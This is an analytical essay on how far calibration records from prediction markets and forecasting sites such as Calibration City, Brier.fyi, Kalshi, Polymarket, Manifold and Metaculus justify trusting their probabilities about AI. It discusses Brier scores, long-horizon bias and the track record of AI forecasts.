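# How far Calibration City's record supports trusting prediction markets about AI

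## What Calibration City measured and what its author concluded

Calibration City was a website that compared past prices on prediction markets with what later happened. On a prediction market, a contract pays a fixed sum if an event happens, so its price can be read as a probability. For example, a contract that pays $1 and trades at 27 cents implies a 27% chance. A hobbyist developer who goes by wasabipesto built the first version in July 2023 and launched a successor, Brier.fyi, in 2025. Both sites use data from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, all of which publish probabilities about AI.

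A newcomer has little basis for judging those probabilities. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of such questions on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, gives figures from early 2025. Prices on Polymarket and Kalshi implied a 27% and a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) within the year. Manifold's price implied a 14% chance that AGI would arrive that year, and Metaculus forecasters expected it around the middle of 2030. Someone who asks why anyone should believe these numbers may well be shown a chart from Calibration City; one tweeted screenshot of the site drew 45,000 views. On the project's funding page, *Calibration City*, the developer, wasabipesto, complained that people often cited the old site as proof that markets are accurate "without explanation or context", and that almost nobody had read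 the page that explained the chart.

### The four platforms

People trade with real money on Polymarket, which opened in 2020, and on Kalshi, which opened in 2021. Both match buyers with sellers through an order book, according to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026). A review committee settles questions on Kalshi, while on Polymarket someone proposes an outcome, and it stands unless someone else challenges it within two hours.

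Manifold is also a market, but its users trade with play money and, as *Forecasting tools and prediction markets* notes, write the questions. Metaculus, founded in 2015, has no trading. People submit probabilities, the site combines them, and good forecasters earn reputation. Metaculus is therefore a forecasting platform (any site that publishes crowd probabilities) but not strictly a prediction market, though wasabipesto calls its questions "markets" too.

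### Calibration, accuracy and the base rate

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, which is different from being right. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen.

Suppose four of ten questions resolve YES, meaning that the event happened. The share that resolves YES, here 40%, is the base rate. Ann answers 40% to all ten. She is perfectly calibrated, since four of the ten events happened, but her answers don't indicate which four. Ben answers 80% to five of the questions, four of which resolve YES, and 0% to the other five, none of which do. Ben's answers are far more useful, but a calibration chart would show both of them as perfectly calibrated.

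The Brier score tells them apart. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for YES, 0 for NO), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, in the example that Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) works through. Ann's average comes to 0.24 and Ben's to 0.08. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, makes the same complaint about calibration with sports. A market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated and worthless, while one that named each winner outright and missed 1% of the time would be slightly miscalibrated and extremely good. (Their Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.01.)

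But a raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions people ask. Suppose a platform splits next month's inflation figure into twenty ranges and opens a market on each. Exactly one will resolve YES. Someone who knows nothing about inflation can put 5% on every range and earn a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks better than Ben's. The usual fix is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the score earned by always forecasting the base rate. Ben's skill score is 0.67, while Ann and the person who put 5% on every range both get 0.

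### How the site drew its charts

By mid-2024 Calibration City included over 130,000 markets. To draw a calibration chart, the software took one probability for each resolved market, sorted the markets into bins by that probability, and plotted the share of each bin that had resolved YES. Users could filter the sample by keyword, category, length or trading volume (the total amount traded), and could give more weight to some markets, such as those with more traders. A second page plotted accuracy against features such as volume or length, so users could look at how accurate markets were when they were more than a year from resolution.

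A market's price can change every day, so measuring calibration requires choosing which price to count. Calibration City offered the price at a particular moment or a time-weighted average over the market's whole life. The average can make accurate prices look underconfident. A LessWrong thread, *Prediction markets are consistently underconfident*, began with a chart from the site in which prices were closer to 50% than they should have been. One reply explained much of the gap with the example of a market on whether a coin will land heads. The price is 50% before the flip and either 100% or 0% after it. If each phase lasts equally long, the time-weighted average is 75% for markets where the coin lands heads and 25% for those where it lands tails. Every market in the 75% bin therefore resolved YES, and every market in the 25% bin resolved NO. A chart of these averages makes the traders look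 badly underconfident, even though the price was exactly right at each moment.

Another reader of the thread switched the setting to the price at each market's midpoint. Manifold then looked almost perfectly calibrated, Kalshi looked, if anything, overconfident, and Metaculus still looked underconfident. So much of the supposed bias came from the averaging, though perhaps not all of it.

Using a market's price at its midpoint also relies on hindsight, because traders in a market that might resolve early don't know when its midpoint is. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a later attempt to do this analysis from scratch, ran into a version of this problem when a commenter objected that it had selected markets using facts known only afterwards. Its author then found that Manifold overwrites a market's planned closing date with the actual one when it resolves early, and decided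 to take the post down. Any site that relies on Manifold's dates probably has some of the same problem. For a question like "AGI before 2030?", it matters a lot whether a price "one month before close" means a month before the deadline or a month before the event.

With those cautions, wasabipesto concluded from the first site that prediction markets are "pretty well calibrated". Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports the same broad pattern in a study of about a million resolved questions from the same four platforms.

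### Matching markets by hand

Visitors also wanted a ranking of the platforms. The site could calculate a Brier score for each one, but wasabipesto was "always reluctant" to show overall scores because the platforms' questions differ so much. Some platforms generate dozens of markets a day on whether a number will land in a given range. Others have far fewer questions, which run longer and are more uncertain. As the twenty inflation markets show, a platform of the first kind can get a very good score even if its traders have no special knowledge of the outcome.

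In Manifund's *Six Projects in Search of an Investor*, the page for an earlier grant, wasabipesto also wrote of not wanting to reward sites that might "game" calibration statistics, and proposed building a common set of questions. On the same page, one of Manifold's evaluators praised calibration as "a kind of signal that's hard to fake". That seems roughly right for a single forecaster on a fixed set of questions, but wrong for a platform that chooses its own questions, because enough coin flips priced at 50% would make any site look very well calibrated.

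The resulting site, Brier.fyi, groups matched markets, which ask nearly the same question on different platforms, and grades them against each other. The 2024 plan was for GPT-4 to do most of the sorting, but the developer has done it by hand, following a rule in the code's documentation, *Project Themis* (wasabipesto, 2023). Two markets match if the differences in their resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding the outcome) would move the probability by 1% or less. For example, two markets that run for over six months and close a day apart usually match.

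Calibration City's author sorts all markets by volume, number of traders or length, picks one that seems interesting, and looks for equivalents on the other platforms. The author then chooses one "authoritative" market per platform, checks that their histories overlap and their resolutions agree, and links them.

This is a sensible way to compare platforms fairly, but it affects which questions enter the sample, and that matters for AI. Sorting by volume and number of traders favours busy markets. A question gets in only if at least two platforms asked it in nearly the same words. If two platforms settled the same event in opposite ways, the pair would presumably fail the last check, so the sample should contain few cases in which the wording decided the outcome.

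The AGI questions of early 2025 show how much this leaves out. Polymarket and Kalshi both asked whether OpenAI would announce AGI, so those two might conceivably match. Manifold asked whether AGI would arrive, on a fairly loose definition. The Metaculus question, as *Forecasting AGI* describes it, required robotic abilities and fixed scores on a test of academic knowledge and a test of coding. The Manifold and Metaculus questions could not be linked under any reading of the 1% rule.

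### The 2025 results

Brier.fyi had 931 linked markets when wasabipesto announced it around the start of June 2025. Each group of linked markets needs at least two, so these covered at most 465 separate questions across all topics. They were taken from a pool that had passed 130,000 markets a year earlier.

The headline result was that one month before close, 62% of markets were within 30 percentage points of the correct outcome, "representing a Brier score of 0.09". It would be easy to read 0.09 as the average score. It is the score of a market exactly 30 points off (0.3 squared), which is to say the cut-off that 62% of markets beat. The average could be quite different. If the 62% were all spot on and the other 38% only just missed the cut-off, the average would be about 0.03. If the 62% were all 30 points off and the rest completely wrong, it would be about 0.44. Answering 50% to everything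 earns 0.25, which falls inside that range, so this statistic taken alone doesn't even establish that the markets beat a coin. (They very probably did. It just takes a different number to show it.)

The same result means that in 38% of markets, the price with a month to go was still more than 30 points from the outcome, either below 70% for an event that happened or above 30% for one that didn't. That may be respectable, since some questions are uncertain until the last week, but it is a weaker finding than "markets are accurate" suggests to someone who has only seen the chart.

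No platform did best on every topic. Kalshi led overall, but only by a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus did best on scientific topics. With a few hundred questions spread over many categories, a lead of a few percent could easily be luck, and the announcement gave no margins of error. The science result is suggestive for AI because Metaculus is the platform where no money changes hands. But the announcement gave no separate score for AI or technology, and questions about AI may have contributed little to Metaculus's record on science.

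There is little reason to suspect the developer, wasabipesto, of favouritism. In an earlier version of the documentation, wasabipesto disclosed using Manifold much more than the other platforms and accepting bounties from its team in both play money and real money. Manifold still ranked low enough that Austin Chen, one of its founders and the project's largest donor, wrote that he was "slightly peeved". The underlying database is public, so anyone can redo the grading. Around the end of 2025, wasabipesto closed the funding project but said that Brier.fyi would continue to update.

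### Whether the record carries over to AI

The best objection to using any of this for AI came from somebody who was paying for it. Ryan Kidd gave the project $2,000 in 2024, and one of the reasons was AI: Kidd hoped that Calibration City would track the accuracy of AI forecasts, and urged wasabipesto to build an interface for predictions about AI capabilities and about the companies trying to build AGI. Under reservations, Kidd then wrote that the AI questions of most interest might belong to "a class of long-horizon predictions", one that closed, short-horizon markets represent poorly. (A question's horizon is the time between a forecast and its resolution.)

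A site that scores resolved markets can include a question with a 2040 deadline only once it has resolved, and before 2040 a question of the form "will X happen by then?" can normally resolve only YES. The record therefore contains few long questions at any given time, and the ones that closed before their deadlines are not a fair sample of the rest. More data of the same kind won't fix that quickly. Even a perfect score on questions that lasted three months wouldn't show whether the same crowd can forecast ten years ahead. Only studies of resolved markets can begin to measure how far accuracy falls with longer horizons and thin trading.

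The developer, wasabipesto, didn't dispute any of it, agreed that AI forecasting was very important, and promised to make it one of the site's main topics. wasabipesto added that the most important AI questions would be long-horizon ones and that past performance might not reflect future accuracy, "but I'm sure there is still plenty to learn."

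## What resolved markets show about long horizons and thin trading

Ryan Kidd's worry about long-horizon questions is partly testable, because researchers can check whether a resolved market's prices were less accurate months before it ended than in its last hour. Le (2026) made this comparison in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* for 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, using 353 million trades up to the end of 2025.

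### Prices far from resolution sit too close to 50%

Le sorted the trades by topic, size and horizon, and fitted the same formula to each group:

logit(P) = a + b·logit(p)

Here p is the price, read as a probability, and P is the estimated share of contracts at that price that resolved YES. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. A negative intercept, a, means that YES came up less often overall than the prices would otherwise imply. The recalibration slope, b, is the factor by which to stretch prices away from 50% (if above 1) or pull them towards it (if below 1). When a is 0 and b is 1, prices need no correction.

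On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 for trades in the last hour, which is almost perfect, and 1.32 for trades more than a month before the close. If a is 0, a slope of 1.32 means that the odds implied by a price should be raised to the power 1.32. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, which become 3.06. That is a probability of about 75%, a few points above the favourite's price. A price of 10 cents implies odds of 0.111, which become 0.055. That is a probability of about 5%, half of what the long shot's price implies.

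The average hides large differences between topics:

| Topic | Kalshi, last hour | Kalshi, 1 week to 1 month | Kalshi, beyond 1 month | Polymarket, beyond 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.42 | 1.20 | – |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 | – |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.11 | 0.96 | – |

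The table shows exceptions to the long-horizon pattern, which Le describes as common to every topic. Entertainment prices on Kalshi were about right more than a month out. On Polymarket, political prices needed to be stretched well away from 50% between a week and a month out (1.67), but hardly at all beyond a month.

The mix of contracts could also explain the pattern, since some contracts, such as hourly bitcoin markets, are never open a month ahead. To check, Le followed 2,859 Kalshi contracts that people had traded at every stage, from over a month out to the last day. The slope was still higher beyond a month than in the last day, at 1.63 versus 1.34 for politics and 1.37 versus 0.89 for sports. The slopes for crypto and weather became erratic because few of those contracts stay open that long.

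Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found much the same thing before Kalshi or Polymarket opened. They used 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 on Intrade, an earlier real-money exchange. Events trading at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. These correspond to recalibration slopes of about 1.2 and 1.4. For politics alone, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%, or slopes of about 1.5 and 1.8, close to those for Kalshi's political markets two decades later. The bias was stronger for prices recorded more than 100 days before expiry.

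Page and Clemen concluded that markets on events a year or more away would either have biased prices or attract no trading, because traders are reluctant to tie up money for so long. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) treats this reluctance as a problem that Kalshi and Polymarket still have. But Page and Clemen's long-horizon evidence comes from sport and elections. The markets on other subjects in their sample lasted 42 days on average and 107 at most.

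### Why the correction doesn't transfer neatly to AI

Nobody has estimated a slope for AI, so we can't assume that applying a slope of 1.32 to the price of an AI milestone in 2029 would give a better probability. Le's six Kalshi topics don't include AI, and the comparison leaves out the 42.5% of Polymarket markets classified as "Other", which include technology launches.

We also can't apply the other topics' slopes to AI markets with much confidence. When Le left out one topic and predicted its slopes from the remaining five, the predictions were poor. If AI markets on Kalshi behave like entertainment markets, a price of 70 cents more than a month before resolution implies a probability of about 69%, and 10 cents implies about 11%. If they behave like politics markets, the same prices imply about 81% and 2%. The fivefold difference at 10 cents matters for estimating the chance of a rare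 AI disaster.

These conversions also assume that the intercept, a, is 0, but it often isn't. In crypto, where the intercepts were largest, their average size was 0.41. An intercept of that size would move the corrected 75% in the first example down to 67% or up to 82%, depending on its sign. Le also estimated that about half of the variation in slopes between groups was estimation error, after accounting for the correlation between trades on the same event.

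Le's study groups all trades made more than a month ahead into a single open-ended bin, so a trade made five weeks ahead counts alongside one made three years ahead. The Kalshi data begin in July 2021 and the Polymarket data in March 2023, so no trade in the study can have had a horizon of five years or more. Le also dropped markets with fewer than 10 trades and all trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents. Both filters make statistical sense, but they remove the thinnest markets and most of the prices one would expect in markets on an AI catastrophe.

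*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades. Its closest category to AI is "Tech", which makes up 3,656 of the 591,187 resolved markets, or 0.6%. Kalshi isn't much help here either, because about 90% of its trading volume is sports betting, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Polymarket's Tech contracts bought below 10 cents lost 20.7% on average, counting each market equally, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6% to 35.7%. At that rate, a 5-cent contract pays out about 4% of the time. Long shots in technology therefore seem overpriced, but by less than a slope of 1.32 would imply, since at that slope a 5-cent contract would pay out about 2% of the time.

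Even this result is fragile. The Tech loss is 18.9% when weighted by money spent, but the interval includes zero. Across all topics, long shots lost 6.3% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each market equal weight, and gained 4.1% when they first grouped related markets into events. Grouping could matter a good deal for technology, where the 4,308 traded markets belonged to only 1,016 events.

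### Manifold markets three days after opening

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an August 2026 LessWrong post, addresses the question more directly because it scores AI markets separately. It covers Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets, excluding the roughly one-third that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders. It uses each market's price three days after opening, at its midpoint, and three days before resolution.

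The main measure was the Brier skill score, on which Ann got 0 and Ben got 0.67. If the base rate is r, answering r to every question earns a Brier score of r(1 − r), which is the score to beat.

Three days after opening, markets that would go on to last a year had a skill score of about zero, meaning their prices carried essentially no information beyond the base rate. Three days before resolution, the longest-lived markets had gone from the lowest skill to the highest. The author was puzzled that the gap between the two scores widened as markets got longer. Part of the explanation may be that the two measurements are only a day apart in a seven-day market but almost a year apart in a year-long one, which gives traders much more time to learn.

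The zero is discouraging for distant AI questions, but it doesn't separate the effect of a long horizon from the effect of thin trading. A year-long market on its third day is far from resolving and has had only three days of trading. A market on AGI by 2030 that opened in 2023 is also far from resolving, but it has been trading for much longer. The midpoint prices are a better guide to a market like that, and they did have some skill.

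Early prices were also too high, by about 8 percentage points on average. The gap fell to about 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point just before resolution. The author didn't know why early prices were too high. It was probably partly because they bunched around 50%, while only about 36% of Manifold's markets resolve YES. A batch of 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions for 2024, of which only 16% resolved YES, probably also contributed. Early prices in that batch were worse predictors than the base rate, with a skill score of −0.277.

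By topic, AI came out in the middle. The last column converts early skill back into a Brier score:

| Manifold topic | Markets | Base rate | Early skill | Midpoint skill | Late skill | Early Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 333 | 36.6% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 | 0.16 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 | 0.17 |
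| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 | 0.18 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 | 0.20 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 | 0.16 |

For AI as a whole, answering 31.8% to every question would have given a Brier score of 0.217. The early prices improved on that by 16.5%, to about 0.18. The conversion is useful for comparing the ChatGPT and AI safety rows, which both have a Brier score of 0.16. Traders knew a fair amount about the ChatGPT questions, but most of the AI safety score came from three quarters of the questions resolving NO.

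Of the 100 topics in the post, AI ranked 42nd for early skill and AI safety ranked 80th. These rankings are weak evidence of a real difference because the topics overlap and the table has no margins of error and doesn't control for market length. If AI safety questions tend to run longer than ChatGPT questions, that alone could produce a gap. By three days before resolution, all six topics were within about 0.05 of each other.

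The bigger problem, which led the author to withdraw the post, is that the filters used hindsight. They selected markets by how long each one lasted and how many traders it ended up with, which can make unbiased prices look biased. Suppose a market asks whether a company will release a model by December, and the company releases it on the market's fifth day. The market resolves YES, and the filters exclude it for lasting less than a week. Removing quick YES results in this way makes the remaining early prices look too high, which is the direction of the 8-point gap. The author found it "surprisingly difficult" to fix the filters while keeping the same markets at all three stages, and no corrected version seems to have appeared. The comparison between topics is probably more reliable than the 8-point figure because every topic went through the same filters, but all of these numbers are provisional.

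### What trading volume buys

Manifold also has many tiny markets, which makes it useful for studying thin trading. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that skill was close to zero at the lowest volumes and rose between 100 and 10,000 mana, the site's play money. Most of the gain came with the first 1,000 mana. Above 10,000, accuracy stopped improving or got slightly worse, perhaps because, as one commenter suggested, people trade most on questions that are fun and hard to predict. Prices did worse than the base rate in new markets with little trading and many months to run.

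These figures also use hindsight, because they group markets by final volume. A market with 200 mana in trades on its third day could be in the 10,000 group because it became popular later. Mana is play money and has no exchange rate with dollars, so "the first 1,000" can't serve as a threshold for Polymarket.

Page and Clemen, by contrast, found that volume had no significant effect on calibration. Both results can be right, because a thin market can be as well calibrated as Ann and just as uninformative. Page and Clemen had also removed the thinnest markets, those with fewer than five transactions or ten contracts.

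More money doesn't always make prices more accurate. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so the larger trades happened at prices that needed more correction. The gap was smaller on Polymarket and could have been due to chance.

The best scores come from busy markets shortly before they resolve. Marginal Revolution quotes Brier scores for Polymarket markets with over $1 million in volume: 0.0256 twelve hours before resolution and 0.0159 a day before. (It is odd for the earlier prices to score better.) Leslie, in *Are Prediction Markets Well-Calibrated?*, collected 7,661 resolved Polymarket markets in 2026 but took price histories only for the 2,000 with the most volume. Their Brier score was 0.042 thirty days out and 0.025 one day out. Without the base rates, it's hard to say how much skill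 those scores reflect. Few markets were priced in the middle of the range, where a forecast is most useful. Only 29 were trading at around 70%, and all but one of them resolved YES. That fits the pattern of prices being too close to 50%, but Leslie warned that a sample that small could be noise.

### What drops out when only resolved markets count

All of these studies, like Calibration City, score only resolved markets, which can greatly distort the results. Suppose 100 markets ask whether various things will happen within five years. Forty of these events will happen, at a steady rate of eight a year, so the correct opening price is 40%. After two years, 16 markets have resolved YES and none has resolved NO, because none has reached its deadline. Scoring the resolved markets at that point would show that events priced at 40% happened 100% of the time, and wrongly suggest that the traders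 were far too sceptical.

Waiting reduces the distortion, but slowly if the platform keeps adding questions. If it opens another 100 such markets at the start of every year, then by the end of the seventh year 200 have resolved YES and 180 have resolved NO. The share of YES is 53%, so a correct price of 40% still looks 13 points too low. AI markets are especially prone to this because so many are about whether a system will reach some milestone by a given year. The distortion is in the opposite direction to the 8-point overestimate on Manifold, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which effect is larger for AI.

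The same thing makes it unclear what counts as a "long" market. The Manifold post measured length from opening to actual resolution, so a five-year question that came true in its second month counts as a two-month market. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note a related problem with their Polymarket data, which end on March 29, 2026. A purchase from January 2024 had over two years to pay off, but one from March 2026 enters their return figures only if the market resolved within weeks. Their results for recent purchases therefore cover only questions that resolved quickly. About 9.5% of the money spent on Tech markets was in markets that had not yet resolved, compared with 1.8% in crypto.

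Void questions also drop out of the data. Le used only contracts that resolved to a definite YES or NO, and the Manifold post excluded markets that resolved as "N/A". If traders put 60% on "AGI by 2027" and the market is voided because nobody can agree on whether the latest system qualifies, that 60% is never scored.

A fairer test would take every question with the same original deadline and score them all together after it passes. For questions about AGI by 2030, that means waiting until 2030. The test also requires the original deadlines, which Manifold's data don't reliably preserve.

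## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI by 2030 yet, but many shorter-term AI questions have resolved. Some of the evidence comes from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, where a probability can change from day to day. The rest comes from surveys and tournaments, where people answer once or every few months and nobody trades. Surveys and tournaments show how hard AI questions have been for well-informed people, but not how well market prices work.

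### The early record on Metaculus

In 2023, people disagreed about whether Metaculus's AI forecasts were better than chance. Pessimists cited the community's Brier score of 0.237, only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. Metaculus replied that this score covered only a small subset of its AI questions, and that the community scored 0.207 across all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions. The site's own forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

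Whether the same crowd looks useless or moderately skilled depends as much on the baseline as on the choice of questions. A baseline of 50% is easy to beat when most questions resolve NO. If 36% of the AI questions resolved YES, as on Manifold, always answering 36% would give a Brier score of 0.230. Against that baseline, 0.237 is slightly worse, while scores of 0.207 and 0.182 correspond to skill scores of 0.10 and 0.21.

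A tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 had a similar result, even though it offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the forecasts were slightly more accurate than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

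Prieto found no clear effect of horizon. Forecasts made about two years before resolution scored roughly as well as those made less than a year before. This is only weakly reassuring, because the margin of error on the horizon effect was ±0.002. If that is per day, as seems likely, a drop of 0.7 for each extra year of horizon could have gone undetected, and the average score was 0.70 on a scale where chance earns 0. Some questions had horizons of more than six years, and none of those could have reached its end date by 2023.

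### Forecasts for 2025

In an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. Over a third of respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
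|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
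| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld, so the last figure in that row may refer to the earlier number.)

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median after it was about 10% too high. Pooling the two groups gave a median of 40%.

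The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Many respondents assumed that it would double or triple in a year. The starting figure they saw was also out of date, but tripling the true figure of about $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they weren't sceptics about AI.

The survey's yes-or-no questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much about accuracy. The forecast for the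 fourth area, persuasion, was 40% when OpenAI dropped it from its list of risks, which voided the question.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people made forecasts about both the next few years and catastrophes as late as 2100. They were experts on the various risks and superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

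Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters estimated a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts estimated 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the scores that AI achieved a probability of between 7% and 20%, and experts between 21% and 44%.

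Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and on climate technology the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts may have done better on AI only because they expect more of the technology they work on, which would also explain why they did worse on hydrogen. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

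The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So if one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, we can't use their short-run scores to decide whom to believe. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later.

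These results don't show that short-run skill fails to carry over to long-run questions. The correlation is between short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100, and nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are accurate. If skill did carry over, one might expect good forecasters to lean towards the right answer, whatever it is, so the lack of any lean is mildly discouraging. But 38 questions may be too few to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. The next batch resolves in 2030 and includes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

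The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report on the spring 2026 round, found that experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050.

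The experts' median forecast on a short-run question in the same round already looks too low. They predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four-fifths of the expected rise in under three weeks. The median will be right only if the record barely moves for the rest of the year.

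### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous math problems, and six were still unsolved at the start of 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

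Few forecasts came close. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. In May 2026, the price on Manifold's market *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* implied a 27% chance by the end of 2028.

Metaculus had a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people were forecasting. Their median was June 2035 in November 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026, so the forecast moved in the wrong direction in the months before the breakthrough.

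Metaculus's median forecast for the Riemann hypothesis itself was in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved only to 2035 just before the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though not close to 2026. Professionals were surprised too. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before the announcement. *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown on OpenAI's decision that September to try its model on all six problems: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

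One of the better forecasts came from a tiny market. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had 16 traders, and its prices implied about a 25% chance of a proof by 2028, mostly by humans and AI working together. With so few traders, the quality of the forecast could easily have been luck.

Other long shots did fail. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that one would before July 2025, and none did. The price on Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* implied a 1% chance that one would by the end of 2025, and none did.

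Some low prices may turn out to be right despite the breakthroughs. In June 2026, the Kalshi prices on Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* implied a 3% chance before 2027 and 13% before 2028. AI has helped to solve two of the problems, but the 3% will probably still look like a good forecast because the contract depends on the Clay Institute announcing an award. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, the institute defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluations. The contract's rules also exclude disproofs, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result amounts to one.

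### Long shots that came true

An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 10% was wrong. It can make the forecast less credible, to a degree that depends on how low the forecast probability was and what alternative forecast it is compared with.

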